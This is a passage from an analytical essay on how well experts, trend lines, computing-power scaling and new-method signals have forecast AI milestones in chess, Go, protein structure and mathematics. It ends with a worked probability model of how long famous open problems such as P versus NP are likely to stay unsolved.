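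Most of these dates were too late. AI systems reached olympiad gold in 2025 and solved open research problems in 2026, so matching the best Putnam entrants must have been feasible by 2026 at the latest. For that task, the 2016 median was about 25 years too late and the 2022 median about one year. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof counts as solving an open problem without further help, the 2023 estimate was 24 years too late, about nine times the interval between the forecast and the proof, which was under three years.

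AI has only partly met the theorem task. It now routinely proves publishable theorems, but people still pose most of the questions. The Go task is harder to judge. Alexander counted it as unmet in June 2023, and laboratories have had little reason to train a Go program on so few games.

For other tasks, the 2016 answers looked accurate at first. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* judged that 10 of the survey's 32 tasks had been achieved by February 2023, while the respondents' probabilities implied about nine. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Multiplying every predicted interval by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29.

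The 2022 respondents did much worse. According to Alexander's judges, ChatGPT achieved five of the tasks about three months after the survey closed. The median forecasts had put those tasks four to ten years away.

Alexander suggests that researchers give an interval that sounds right for a task's difficulty, whatever the year. An answer of "six years" might then be right in 2016 and badly wrong in 2022. The surveys were six years apart, so repeating the same intervals would have moved every date six years later. Across all 32 tasks, the median date moved three years later, about halfway between repeating the same dates and repeating the same intervals. The mathematics answers don't fit this explanation, because the intervals shrank from 35 years to 5 for the Putnam and from 50 to 15 for theorems.

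No later survey of this size seems to have appeared. In July 2025, Katja Grace, who led the series, wrote that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon, under the forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace*. In April 2026, the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

The LEAP panel has newer forecasts from a smaller and more varied group of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey, compared with about 16 minutes for the 2023 survey of AI researchers. They have still been too cautious on at least one question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives their median forecasts for scores on a hard programming benchmark: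 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, though the benchmark's problems change over time.

Superforecasters on the panel now expect faster progress than the experts do on some questions, the reverse of the 2022 tournament. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the superforecasters' median date for AI that succeeds at eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time is 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

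### How the question changed the answer

Half of the respondents in these surveys named the year by which a task would have a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 or 50 years. The two question formats should produce the same forecast but often don't.

Of the three tasks, Go shows the largest gap between the two ways of asking the question. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), people asked to name a year put even odds 8.5 years away. People asked for probabilities gave 25 per cent within 20 years and 60 per cent within 50, which puts even odds roughly 40 years away. For theorems the two groups nearly agreed. The first put even odds 50 years away, and the second gave a 40 per cent chance within 50 years.

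The organisers found that asking for probabilities gave later dates in most cases. *Scoring forecasts* checked ten of the tasks and found a later date for five, the same date for three and an earlier date for two, so a forecaster can't correct for the difference by subtracting a fixed number of years. The pooled estimates give both forms of the question equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

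Describing the event differently had an even larger effect. In 2023 the pooled estimate was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For respondents asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap probably comes from how the questions were asked. People who got the occupation question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, which may have made them think of more obstacles.

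Such large effects suggest that many respondents made up an answer on the spot. People can know how to build AI systems without having a settled view about their future, and in 2023 fewer than 8 per cent of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when machines would reach this level.

### Experts and non-experts in 2012

The claim that experts predict AI no better than anyone else rests largely on Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 finding that experts and non-experts both favoured dates 16 to 25 years away. They counted people in AI research, software and related fields as experts, and journalists, writers and amateurs as non-experts. Because they compared AI practitioners with the public, their data cannot show how either group compares with grandmasters or mathematicians.

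Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

They found the same preference for 16 to 25 years among 15 predictions that had already failed, and took it as a warning about the newer ones. The resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had already passed, so the failures had to come from people who had expected AI early. The failure of a twenty-year prediction made in 1960 doesn't show that one made in 2010 will also fail.

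The study's summary of research on when experts perform well is more useful. Experts do best on repeated tasks with quick feedback, especially when they can break the problem into parts. A grandmaster gets feedback on chess moves in every game but may make only one forecast about machines in a lifetime. Programmers have the same difficulty, although they see each year how far their programs have improved.

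### Why domain experts were late

Kasparov and Smyslov went wrong by assuming that a program needed human understanding to win at chess. This explains other cases less well. Bobby Fischer thought a computer could become champion, and Ken Dill and his colleagues, who studied proteins, were too optimistic in 2007. Some programmers, including Hyatt on chess and Levy on Go, made the same assumption as Kasparov. McCarthy did too, but he thought programmers would soon supply the understanding, so his forecast was too early. The assumption can therefore make forecasts either too late or too early.

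Knowing a machine's weaknesses was more useful for short-term forecasts. John Tromp won his bet about Go programs, and players on a Go forum correctly predicted when programs would gain their next rank. Kasparov's 1988 forecast is the obvious exception.

### What practitioners knew and wanted

Practitioners know which methods are improving and sometimes what their own laboratory plans to build. They may also want investors, employers or colleagues to believe in the work. Both could explain why Hsu and the rest of the Deep Thought team gave dates three to five years too early. Armstrong and Sotala mention the simpler reason that people are often good at estimating how long a project will take unless they are working on it themselves.

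A personal stake does not explain enough of the errors. Hans Berliner's forecast was as early as the Deep Thought team's, though he was not building the machine. Rémi Coulom had good reason to be hopeful about Go programs, but his forecast was eight years late. General optimism about AI does not seem to matter much either. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted AI progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later.

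Whether the practitioner belonged to a team with a serious chance of success may matter more. Hsu's team and Demis Hassabis knew their own plans, and the dates they forecast were between two months and five years too early. Programmers outside those teams, such as Hyatt in 1993 and Coulom in 2014, could not see the plans and forecast dates that were much too late. Hiroshi Yamashita, also an outsider, used a trend line and was only a year too early. These cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest asking what a practitioner can see before relying on general expertise.

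### Did people learn too much from earlier failures?

Levy won two bets against people who expected faster progress, then became far too cautious. Ken Thompson's memory of over-optimistic chess forecasts probably made a panel's audience more doubtful about Go. The forecasts in the table seem to show the same shift towards caution. Five of the six that practitioners made before 1985 were too early, but of the ten they made from 1989 onwards, only three were clearly too early and five were too late.

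Part of this change would have happened even if nobody had learned anything. A forecast made four years before an event can be at most four years early, but it can be any number of years late. If someone had always expected a computer chess champion in twenty years, their forecast would have been 20 years too early in 1957, 4 years too late in 1981 and 16 years too late in 1993. They would appear to have become steadily more cautious, even though their answer never changed.

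Changes in one person's forecasts are better evidence. Levy's and Hyatt's later chess forecasts were both worse than their earlier ones. Levy said afterwards that years of hearing over-optimistic predictions had influenced him, but Hyatt's reason was a technical weakness in his program, so that explanation doesn't fit him. But I. J. Good improved his forecast by moving his date later, and Christian Szegedy improved his by moving it earlier.

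Forecasters with both kinds of expertise made errors ranging from −48 to +17 years. If knowing the field makes people forecast too late and knowing machines makes them forecast too early, these errors should have fallen in between. The method seems to have mattered more than the person, since three of these forecasters would have done better to trust their trend lines. Levy's trend line was off by three years and his later judgement by seventeen. AlQuraishi's published extrapolation was off by two years and his private expectation by eight, although he reported the private one only afterwards. Stephen Coles had a chess trend line that pointed to 1997, but he chose 1994 because of IBM's plans.

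### Were the cautious experts unreasonable?

A cautious forecast can be reasonable even if the event comes early. When Coulom said "maybe ten years", he may have meant even odds within ten years. A constant yearly chance would then be 6.7 per cent, or about 13 per cent within two years. AlphaGo beat Lee after two years, which would have been surprising under that forecast but far from impossible.

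The same calculation works for any ratio *r* in the table. If the stated date meant even odds and the yearly chance was constant, the forecaster gave the machine a chance of

1 − 2^(−1/*r*)

of succeeding as early as it did. For Gowers this is at most 27 per cent, for Levy in 1989 about 20, and for Hyatt in 1993 about 12. When the machine was late, the chance of waiting at least that long is 2^(−1/*r*). For Simon and Newell's chess forecast that gives 6 per cent, so their optimism looks worse than Hyatt's caution.

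Nearly all the forecasts about mathematics depended on how fast language models would improve, so they were not independent. A forecaster who was wrong about the rate of improvement would have been wrong about the Putnam, the olympiad and the theorems together. Several mild surprises among these forecasts therefore don't add up to strong evidence, as independent surprises would.

The choice of fields also favours optimists, since machines succeeded in all four. The 2016 survey includes tasks on which cautious forecasts would have been more accurate. Its respondents gave even odds that a machine would beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds within four years, and 90 per cent odds within six. According to Alexander, no machine had done so by mid-2023, and none could fold laundry as well as a shop employee, which the respondents had expected by about 2022. Someone who studied only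 those two tasks would conclude that AI researchers expect progress too soon.

Some forecasting mistakes were avoidable at the time. Kasparov left no room for error when he said that no machine would ever beat him. An even clearer case is in the 2022 survey, where the median respondent expected a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Alexander's judges ruled that a program called Pluribus had already reached that level in 2019, so respondents could have avoided this mistake without any knowledge of the future.

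## Combining the signals into a forecast

David Levy, Mohammed AlQuraishi and Stephen Coles each had a good trend line and then chose a worse date. A fixed procedure can't guarantee a good forecast, but it makes the forecaster give a reason for leaving the trend. The four fields suggest these steps:

1. Fix the event that will settle the forecast.
2. Find a scale that measures both people and machines.
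3. Fit the trend and work out how uncertain its date is.
4. Convert planned computing power into an expected gain.
5. Look for a new method or a well-funded newcomer.
6. Widen the range to allow for the size of past errors.
7. Give a probability for each year.

Only chess had enough data for every step.

### The event and the scale

Which event to forecast depends on what the forecast is for. For an early warning, the most useful event is the first success by any machine, such as a match win over the champion. Someone deciding whether to spend ten years training for a profession cares more about when ordinary machines will do the work reliably. In chess, those dates were about nine years apart. The first success is harder to predict from a trend because it depends on who decides to pay for an attempt.

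Before publishing, the forecaster can imagine a few borderline results and decide whether each would count. For the Millennium problems, this exercise would have shown that a correct proof counts only after the Clay Institute's two-year wait. The forecast is badly worded if informed people still disagree about whether the event has happened.

The best scale comes from people and machines playing each other, as in chess and Go. Giving both the same problems is the next best thing. Mathematics has had neither for research, but there is now a common scale for the machines. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built it from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that

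score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α measures how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50 per cent when C equals D. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. Suppose α is 3 and the best model starts one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, which gives it a score of 5 per cent. After one, two and three years of average progress, the best score would be 21, 57 and 88 per cent. The score appears to leap in the second year although capability rises steadily.

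The same tests could place people on this scale. If a group of mathematicians scored 50 per cent on a benchmark, their capability would equal its difficulty. But Ho and colleagues think their estimates of the newest benchmarks' difficulty are too high, because few models have done well on them yet. A single number also doesn't show specialisation. Several Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A scale isn't working if a machine's level depends heavily on the opponent or the test, as it did for the Go programs of 1997.

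### Fitting the trend

A forecaster has to choose how much of the past to include. A long series is better if the points scatter evenly around the trend line, but a shorter one makes sense after a break with a known cause, such as the arrival of Monte Carlo search in Go. The forecaster should also choose the units before seeing the date each one gives. Extrapolating in stones and in Elo points gave dates years apart for Go, as did extrapolating in percentages and in log-odds for FrontierMath.

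If the machine is G points behind and gains r points a year, it draws level in T = G/r years. If the gap is uncertain by u points and the yearly gain by v, the date is uncertain by about

√(u² + (Tv)²) / r years.

For chess in 1990, the gap was 348 points, give or take 100, and the gain was 46 points a year, give or take 6. That puts the crossing in about 1998, give or take two and a half years. Nearly all of that margin comes from uncertainty about the gap, so more games between Deep Thought and grandmasters would have improved the forecast more than another decade of old ratings.

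The rate of progress matters more over longer periods. The 95 per cent interval for the yearly gain on Ho and colleagues' scale runs from 0.45 to 0.67 units, so three years' worth of average progress could take anywhere from 2.5 to 3.7 years. A modest error in the rate leads to a larger error in forecasts of task length, which grows exponentially. Ho and colleagues estimated that in October 2028 the best models will be able to complete tasks that take people 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

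When new results keep landing on the same side of a trend line, it's a sign that the line is wrong. The forecast date then keeps moving in one direction, as it did for the open-source olympiad question on Metaculus. If a forecast is sound and revisions in either direction are equally likely, five in a row in the same direction should happen only about one time in sixteen.

### What each signal would have said

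The table gives the date each signal implied, based on the information available in the year shown, with the error in brackets. The forecast events are the 1997 match for chess, the 2016 Lee Sedol match for Go, and a score of about 85 on hard targets in 2020 for proteins. For mathematics, the event is the one specified in each forecast.

| Signal | Chess | Go | Protein structure | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
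| Rating or rank trend | From 1990: 1995–1998 (−2 to +1) | From 2012: 2017–2018 (+1 to +2) | No series | No series |
| Computing power | From 1990: 1994–2019 (−3 to +22) | From 2012: about 2031 (+15) | No usable series | No usable series |
| Benchmark score | No separate series | No series | From 2018: 2021–2023 (+1 to +3) | From March 2026: 90% on FrontierMath Tier 4 by end of 2026 (0) |
| Data growth | No usable series | No usable series | From 2000: 2008 (−12) | No usable series |
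| New method | No date | From late 2014: late 2016 (0) | No date | No date |
| New entrant or announced plan | From 1990: 1992 (−5) | No date | No date | From January 2025: Millennium problem by mid-2026 (0) |
| Expert opinion | From 1989: 2000 (+3) | From 2014: 2024 (+8) | From 2018: 2028 (+8), recalled later | From 2023: long-standing open problem in 2050 (+24) |

Half of the 28 cells have no date. Only expert opinion gave a date in every field, which helps to explain why people rely on it. Where a rating, rank or benchmark score existed, its trend gave a smaller error than expert opinion. This comparison somewhat favors the trends, because their starting years were chosen after the events. A chess trend line drawn in 1967 would have given a date about ten years too early. The forecasts were also made different numbers of years before the events, and a two-year error is much worse for a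 2018 forecast of an event in 2020 than for a 1990 forecast of one in 1997.

The computing-power date for Go is based on Zen, which was 970 Elo points behind the top professionals in 2012. Each doubling of computing power added roughly 100 points, so closing the gap would have taken 9.7 doublings, or about 19 years if computing power doubled every two years. DeepMind ran hundreds of chips together instead of waiting for faster ones. A forecast from computing power should therefore start from what the richest likely competitor could buy rather than from the speed of the average programmer's machine.

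### When computing power predicts performance

The clearest evidence that computing power can predict playing strength comes from Hex. In this game, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, using AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns a game only by playing itself. Jones saved 2,800 versions of the networks during training and played them against one another in about 700 million games. Jones used MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, to set the top of the rating scale.

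On every board, strength stayed flat until a network had enough computing power to beat random play, then rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing power, and levelled off at perfect play. That is about 150 points per doubling, compared with roughly 100 for the Monte Carlo programs in Go and 77 by the old chess rule. Jones sums it up as winning two-thirds of games with twice the computing power, although the Elo formula gives 70 per cent for a 150-point advantage. A player with twice the computing power would also win two-thirds of the time if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its computing power and the highest number won.

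A curve fitted to results on the smaller boards came close to the results on the larger ones. Each step up in board size multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by seven. Perfect play on a 9 by 9 board took just under three hours on one graphics chip, so if the pattern continued, an 11 by 11 board would take about six days and a 13 by 13 board about ten months. These projections would be hard to check because MoHex can't play perfectly on boards that large.

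Jones also found that ten times as much computing power in training could replace about 15 times as much during play. A forecaster who knows only the training budget will therefore miss what a company can gain by running a model for longer, or by running many copies, as OpenAI did for its Navier–Stokes proof.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. In all these experiments the method stayed the same, the program could generate as many practice games as it needed, and strength had one clear measure. Go programs before 2006 did not meet the basic condition, because their designers had no method that could turn faster processors into better play. The easiest check is to run the same program with twice the computing power. If it hardly improves, or improves less with each doubling,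 the forecaster should not extrapolate far.

Even the Hex law gives an amount of computing power, not a date. Somebody still has to decide to spend it.

### Why a smooth law for training loss need not date a skill

Language models have a law almost as smooth as the one for Hex, but it describes the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, averaged over a large collection. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes the usual form as a power law with one term for the size of the model and one for the amount of text:

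L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

Here N is the number of adjustable values in the network and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from small models. As N and D grow, the loss falls towards E. Companies can use this formula to plan a large training run, but almost everyone wants to know when a model will be able to do something, rather than when the loss will reach a certain number.

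Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked the connection between loss and performance on 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on 18 tasks (39 per cent). On the others it jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit, showed no trend, rose and then fell, or got worse. Two research groups had tested ten of the same tasks with somewhat different models and question formats, and their trends differed on three. For one of the three, a reading-comprehension test called BoolQ, the trend probably disappeared only because one group's models covered too narrow a range of loss.

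The mismatch arises partly because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and the words that determine whether a proof is right are a tiny part of that text. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests that this averaging throws away useful information. Its method keeps the loss for individual pieces of text and predicted accuracy on 66 tasks 44 per cent better than the standard S-shaped curves did.

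Some tasks also require many steps to all go right. If a proof has 20 steps and an error in any of them ruins it, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes about 1 per cent of such proofs. At 90 per cent per step it completes 12 per cent, at 95 per cent it completes 36 per cent, and at 98 per cent it completes 67 per cent. The rate per step improves gradually, but anyone who counts only complete proofs sees almost no progress and then a rapid rise. Giving credit for each correct step would reveal the progress earlier. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) notes that some apparent leaps come from this kind of strict scoring, though others may be real.

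*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that training a model further after it has learned to predict text can also shift its scores a great deal, even if the computing power spent on the earlier stage stays the same. A curve based only on the earlier stage would have missed most of what OpenAI's reasoning models gained on FrontierMath.

Forecasts over short distances do better. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested this by withholding the model in a family that used the most computing power and predicting its results from the others. For the models and benchmark in that test, the forecasts were useful if at least some of the other models had used about a hundredth of the target's computing power or more. Without them, the errors grew and the fitted curve became unreliable. A range of 100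 times is ample for a company planning its next model, but much less so for someone forecasting ten years ahead.

Better methods shorten the time further. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so reaching a given level of capability takes about a sixth of the computing power a year later. Suppose a skill needs 100 times the computing power that today's models use. If developers triple the computing power of their training runs every year, they will reach that level in 4.2 years. With sixfold efficiency gains as well, they will reach it in 1.6 years. The second figure applies an average over many benchmarks to a single skill, so it needs a wide margin of error, but a forecast that counts only hardware will usually predict too late a date.

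Chess is still the steadiest example of gains from software. *Q* (2026), a collection of data on the pace of discovery, reports that the chess program Stockfish gained about 675 Elo points on fixed hardware between 2013 and 2026, or around 50 a year. If doubling the computer's speed added about 30 points, Regan's figure for 2014, each year of programming improved Stockfish's rating as much as making the computer about three times as fast.

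Computing power is therefore useful evidence when the method stays the same, the target needs no more than about 100 times the computing power already tested, and earlier increases have improved the skill itself. If any of these conditions is missing, past progress in the skill is better evidence than growth in computing power.

### New methods and newcomers

A new method has usually appeared in public before it outperforms existing programs, as neural networks did in Go and distance prediction did for proteins. It is more likely to succeed if it supplies something they lack and nobody has yet tried it with a large budget. There are also signs when a new group enters the field, such as the DeepMind names on the 2014 Go paper.

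These signs seldom give a date alone, and adding a second scenario is better than moving the old date slightly. DeepMind's involvement brought the result forward by perhaps two years in Go and around four in protein structure. Suppose the existing trend points to eight years from now, and there is an even chance that a large company will enter and bring the result forward by three years. The forecast should then have one peak at five years and another at eight. Averaging them would give 6.5 years, which matches neither scenario.

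Extrapolating an old trend can give a badly wrong forecast when the trend consists of rare improvements by similar methods. In August 2026, *Q* listed the record for the exponent of matrix multiplication as an area where AI had not sped up progress. Six improvements since 2010 had lowered the record by only 0.0024, to about 2.3713. At that pace it would have taken roughly 700 years to reach 2.25, but OpenAI reached it in October.

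*Q* also warns that laboratories may be making discoveries they don't disclose, as when DeepMind at first kept the Fan Hui result secret, so a forecaster should assign some probability to the event having already happened. The newcomer scenario deserves less weight if the company misses its own first date, or if its first result is no better than what already exists. It should still keep some weight after one delay, because IBM was about five years late and still won.

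### From a date to yearly probabilities

Past errors give a measure of how far off trend lines tend to be. The predicted wait divided by the actual wait is 0.73 for Levy's 1986 chess line, 0.80 for Hiroshi Yamashita's Go line, about 1.1 for the 1990 chess line, about 1.4 for the 2012 Go line and 2.0 for AlQuraishi's published protein forecast. If a trend points to ten years from now, errors of that size would put the event between 5 and 14 years away. On a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation of the five ratios corresponds to a factor of about 1.5.

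Five cases are very few, and machines eventually succeeded in all of them. They also leave out the line through the CASP scores up to 2014, which pointed to about 2060. Some probability should therefore go to a long stall. With a central estimate of T years, a spread factor s and a probability q of a stall, the chance that the event happens within t years is

(1 − q) × Φ(ln(t/T) / ln s),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than x standard deviations above its mean.

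For chess in 1990, T is 8 years and s is 1.5. A stall probability of 10 per cent is a guess, but leaving it out would mean assuming the probability is zero.

| By the end of | Chance that a machine has beaten the champion |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 11% |
| 1996 | 22% |
| 1997 | 33% |
| 2000 | 64% |
| 2005 | 85% |

This forecast gives 1997 a probability of about 12 per cent, for a logarithmic score of 2.1. Spreading the probability evenly over the 25 years from 1991 to 2015 would have scored 3.2. Using the rating trend therefore improved the score by 1.1, which is less than "only a year out" might suggest.

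Yearly probabilities also make the forecast easier to correct. If many of a forecaster's events fall outside ranges that should contain 80 per cent of them, the spread factor is too small, though a single miss isn't enough to show this.

### A live example from mathematics

On 2 December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted how many well-known open problems the recent wave of AI results had resolved. Of the 100 problems that papers mention most often, 32 had been resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. How likely is one of the remaining 68 to stay open for another year?

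The simplest model gives every problem the same constant chance. If 68 per cent survive half a year, the yearly rate λ satisfies e^(−λ/2) = 0.68, so

λ = −2 × ln 0.68 = 0.77.

The chance that a problem stays open for a full year is e^(−0.77), or 0.68 × 0.68, which is 46 per cent. After five years, 2 per cent of the problems would remain open.

Sampling error alone makes this uncertain. If the problems were independent, a count of 32 out of 100 would be consistent with any one-year survival chance from about 34 to 59 per cent. They aren't independent, since one theorem can settle several questions. Four papers in OpenAI's October release cite another result from the same release, on the zeros that the Riemann hypothesis concerns (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026).

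The choice of list and period matters even more. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes djbinder's figures for the top 300 problems. Of these, 95 were resolved during 2026, 88 with AI involved and seven by people without AI. *Q* gives a comparable figure for an earlier period, with 13 dated solutions from 2019 to 2025 on the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 open problems, which *Q* scores as 101.

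| Count | Yearly rate | Chance of surviving one more year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 most-discussed problems, 1992–2025 | At most about 0.01 | About 99% |
| Green's list, 2019–2025 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Top 300, January to early December 2026 | 0.42 | 66% |
| 100 most-discussed problems, latest six months | 0.77 | 46% |

The seven problems that people solved without AI give a yearly rate of about 0.03, close to the rate for Green's list. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from AI, so any forecast for next year depends on AI's contribution.

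### Why 46 per cent is the wrong answer for P versus NP

P versus NP was among the problems still open in early December. The 46 per cent figure would mean that someone will probably settle it within a year. There are three reasons not to believe this.

AI solves easier problems first. Suppose 40 of the 100 problems were within reach of current AI and each had a solution rate of 3 per year, while the other 60 each had a rate of only 0.03. After six months, AI would have solved about 31 of the easy problems and one of the hard ones, matching the 32 that djbinder counted. But 59 of the 68 remaining problems would be hard, and 85 per cent of all 68 would stay unsolved for another year. A problem known to be hard would have a 97 per cent chance of staying unsolved that long.

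The six-month total can't distinguish this model from the constant rate, but the next six months will help, because the constant rate predicts about 22 more solutions and the two-group model predicts about eight. A count between the two would suggest that the problems vary more gradually in difficulty, or that the AI models have improved.

Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Paul Erdős's problems, was hoping for this kind of sorting, which would clear away the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems" (Quanta Magazine). Counts of solved problems on his list can mislead. The status of 111 problems changed to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but people had solved some of them years earlier and nobody had noticed. Tao (2026) argues that new open problems are easy to invent but few are worth solving, and compares this to a shortage of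 drinking water beside an ocean. If new problems replace the solved ones on a list, its future solving rate may be weak evidence about the old ones that remain.

The rate has also jumped, from less than one problem a year to 32 in half a year. If it doubled again over the next year, the survival chance would fall from 46 to 33 per cent. The rate could also drop, because much of the recent total came from the first serious attempt on each problem. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI described 63 per cent of the problems in its October release as fully solved, about 6 per cent of all those its model had tried. OpenAI had earlier reported a rate of 45 per cent, presumably for a different selection of problems. Giving the same problems to the same model again would probably add much less. The chance of a solution may therefore rise when a company releases a stronger model or spends more on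 one problem, and stay low in between.

Extrapolating the other way has already gone wrong. *Q* quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who predicted in August that about 99 per cent of current questions would be solved by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, 68 of the 100 most-discussed problems were still open.

Finally, the number of papers that mention a problem is not a measure of its difficulty, because it depends on how useful a solution would be, how old the problem is and how many people work in the area. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which ranks problems by their importance as judged by language models, says it does not forecast which ones will be solved next. OpenAI's October release included solutions or partial solutions to 90 of those 500. The Riemann hypothesis, which was as famous as any problem, was solved in November, while many obscure Erdős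 problems remain unsolved despite attempts. Fame may raise the chance of a solution by attracting effort, but P versus NP attracted plenty of effort before AI without being solved.

A better forecast for P versus NP combines two possibilities. If AI can already find the necessary ideas, or soon will, the rate of 0.77 applies. If the problem is out of reach of current methods, something like the old rate of 0.02 applies. The slower rate also fits the problem's history. The problem dates from 1971, and a standard rule of thumb gives an event that hasn't happened in *n* years a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next year, which here is 1 in 57.

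How much weight to give the first possibility is a matter of judgement. The recent proof of VP ≠ VNP is a reason to raise it, because, as Aaronson notes, researchers had considered that problem a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. But Lance Fortnow argues that the method does not carry over to P versus NP, which favours keeping the weight low.

| Weight on the fast rate | Solved within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
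|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 22% |
| 20% | 12% | 27% | 35% |
| 50% | 28% | 54% | 59% |

Even a forecaster who gives the fast rate a 50 per cent chance of being right should put the chance of a solution within a year at only 28 per cent, about half the 54 per cent that the simple calculation implies. If a year passes without a proof, a forecaster who started with 20 per cent on the fast rate should lower that to about 11 per cent, unless a much stronger model has arrived in the meantime.
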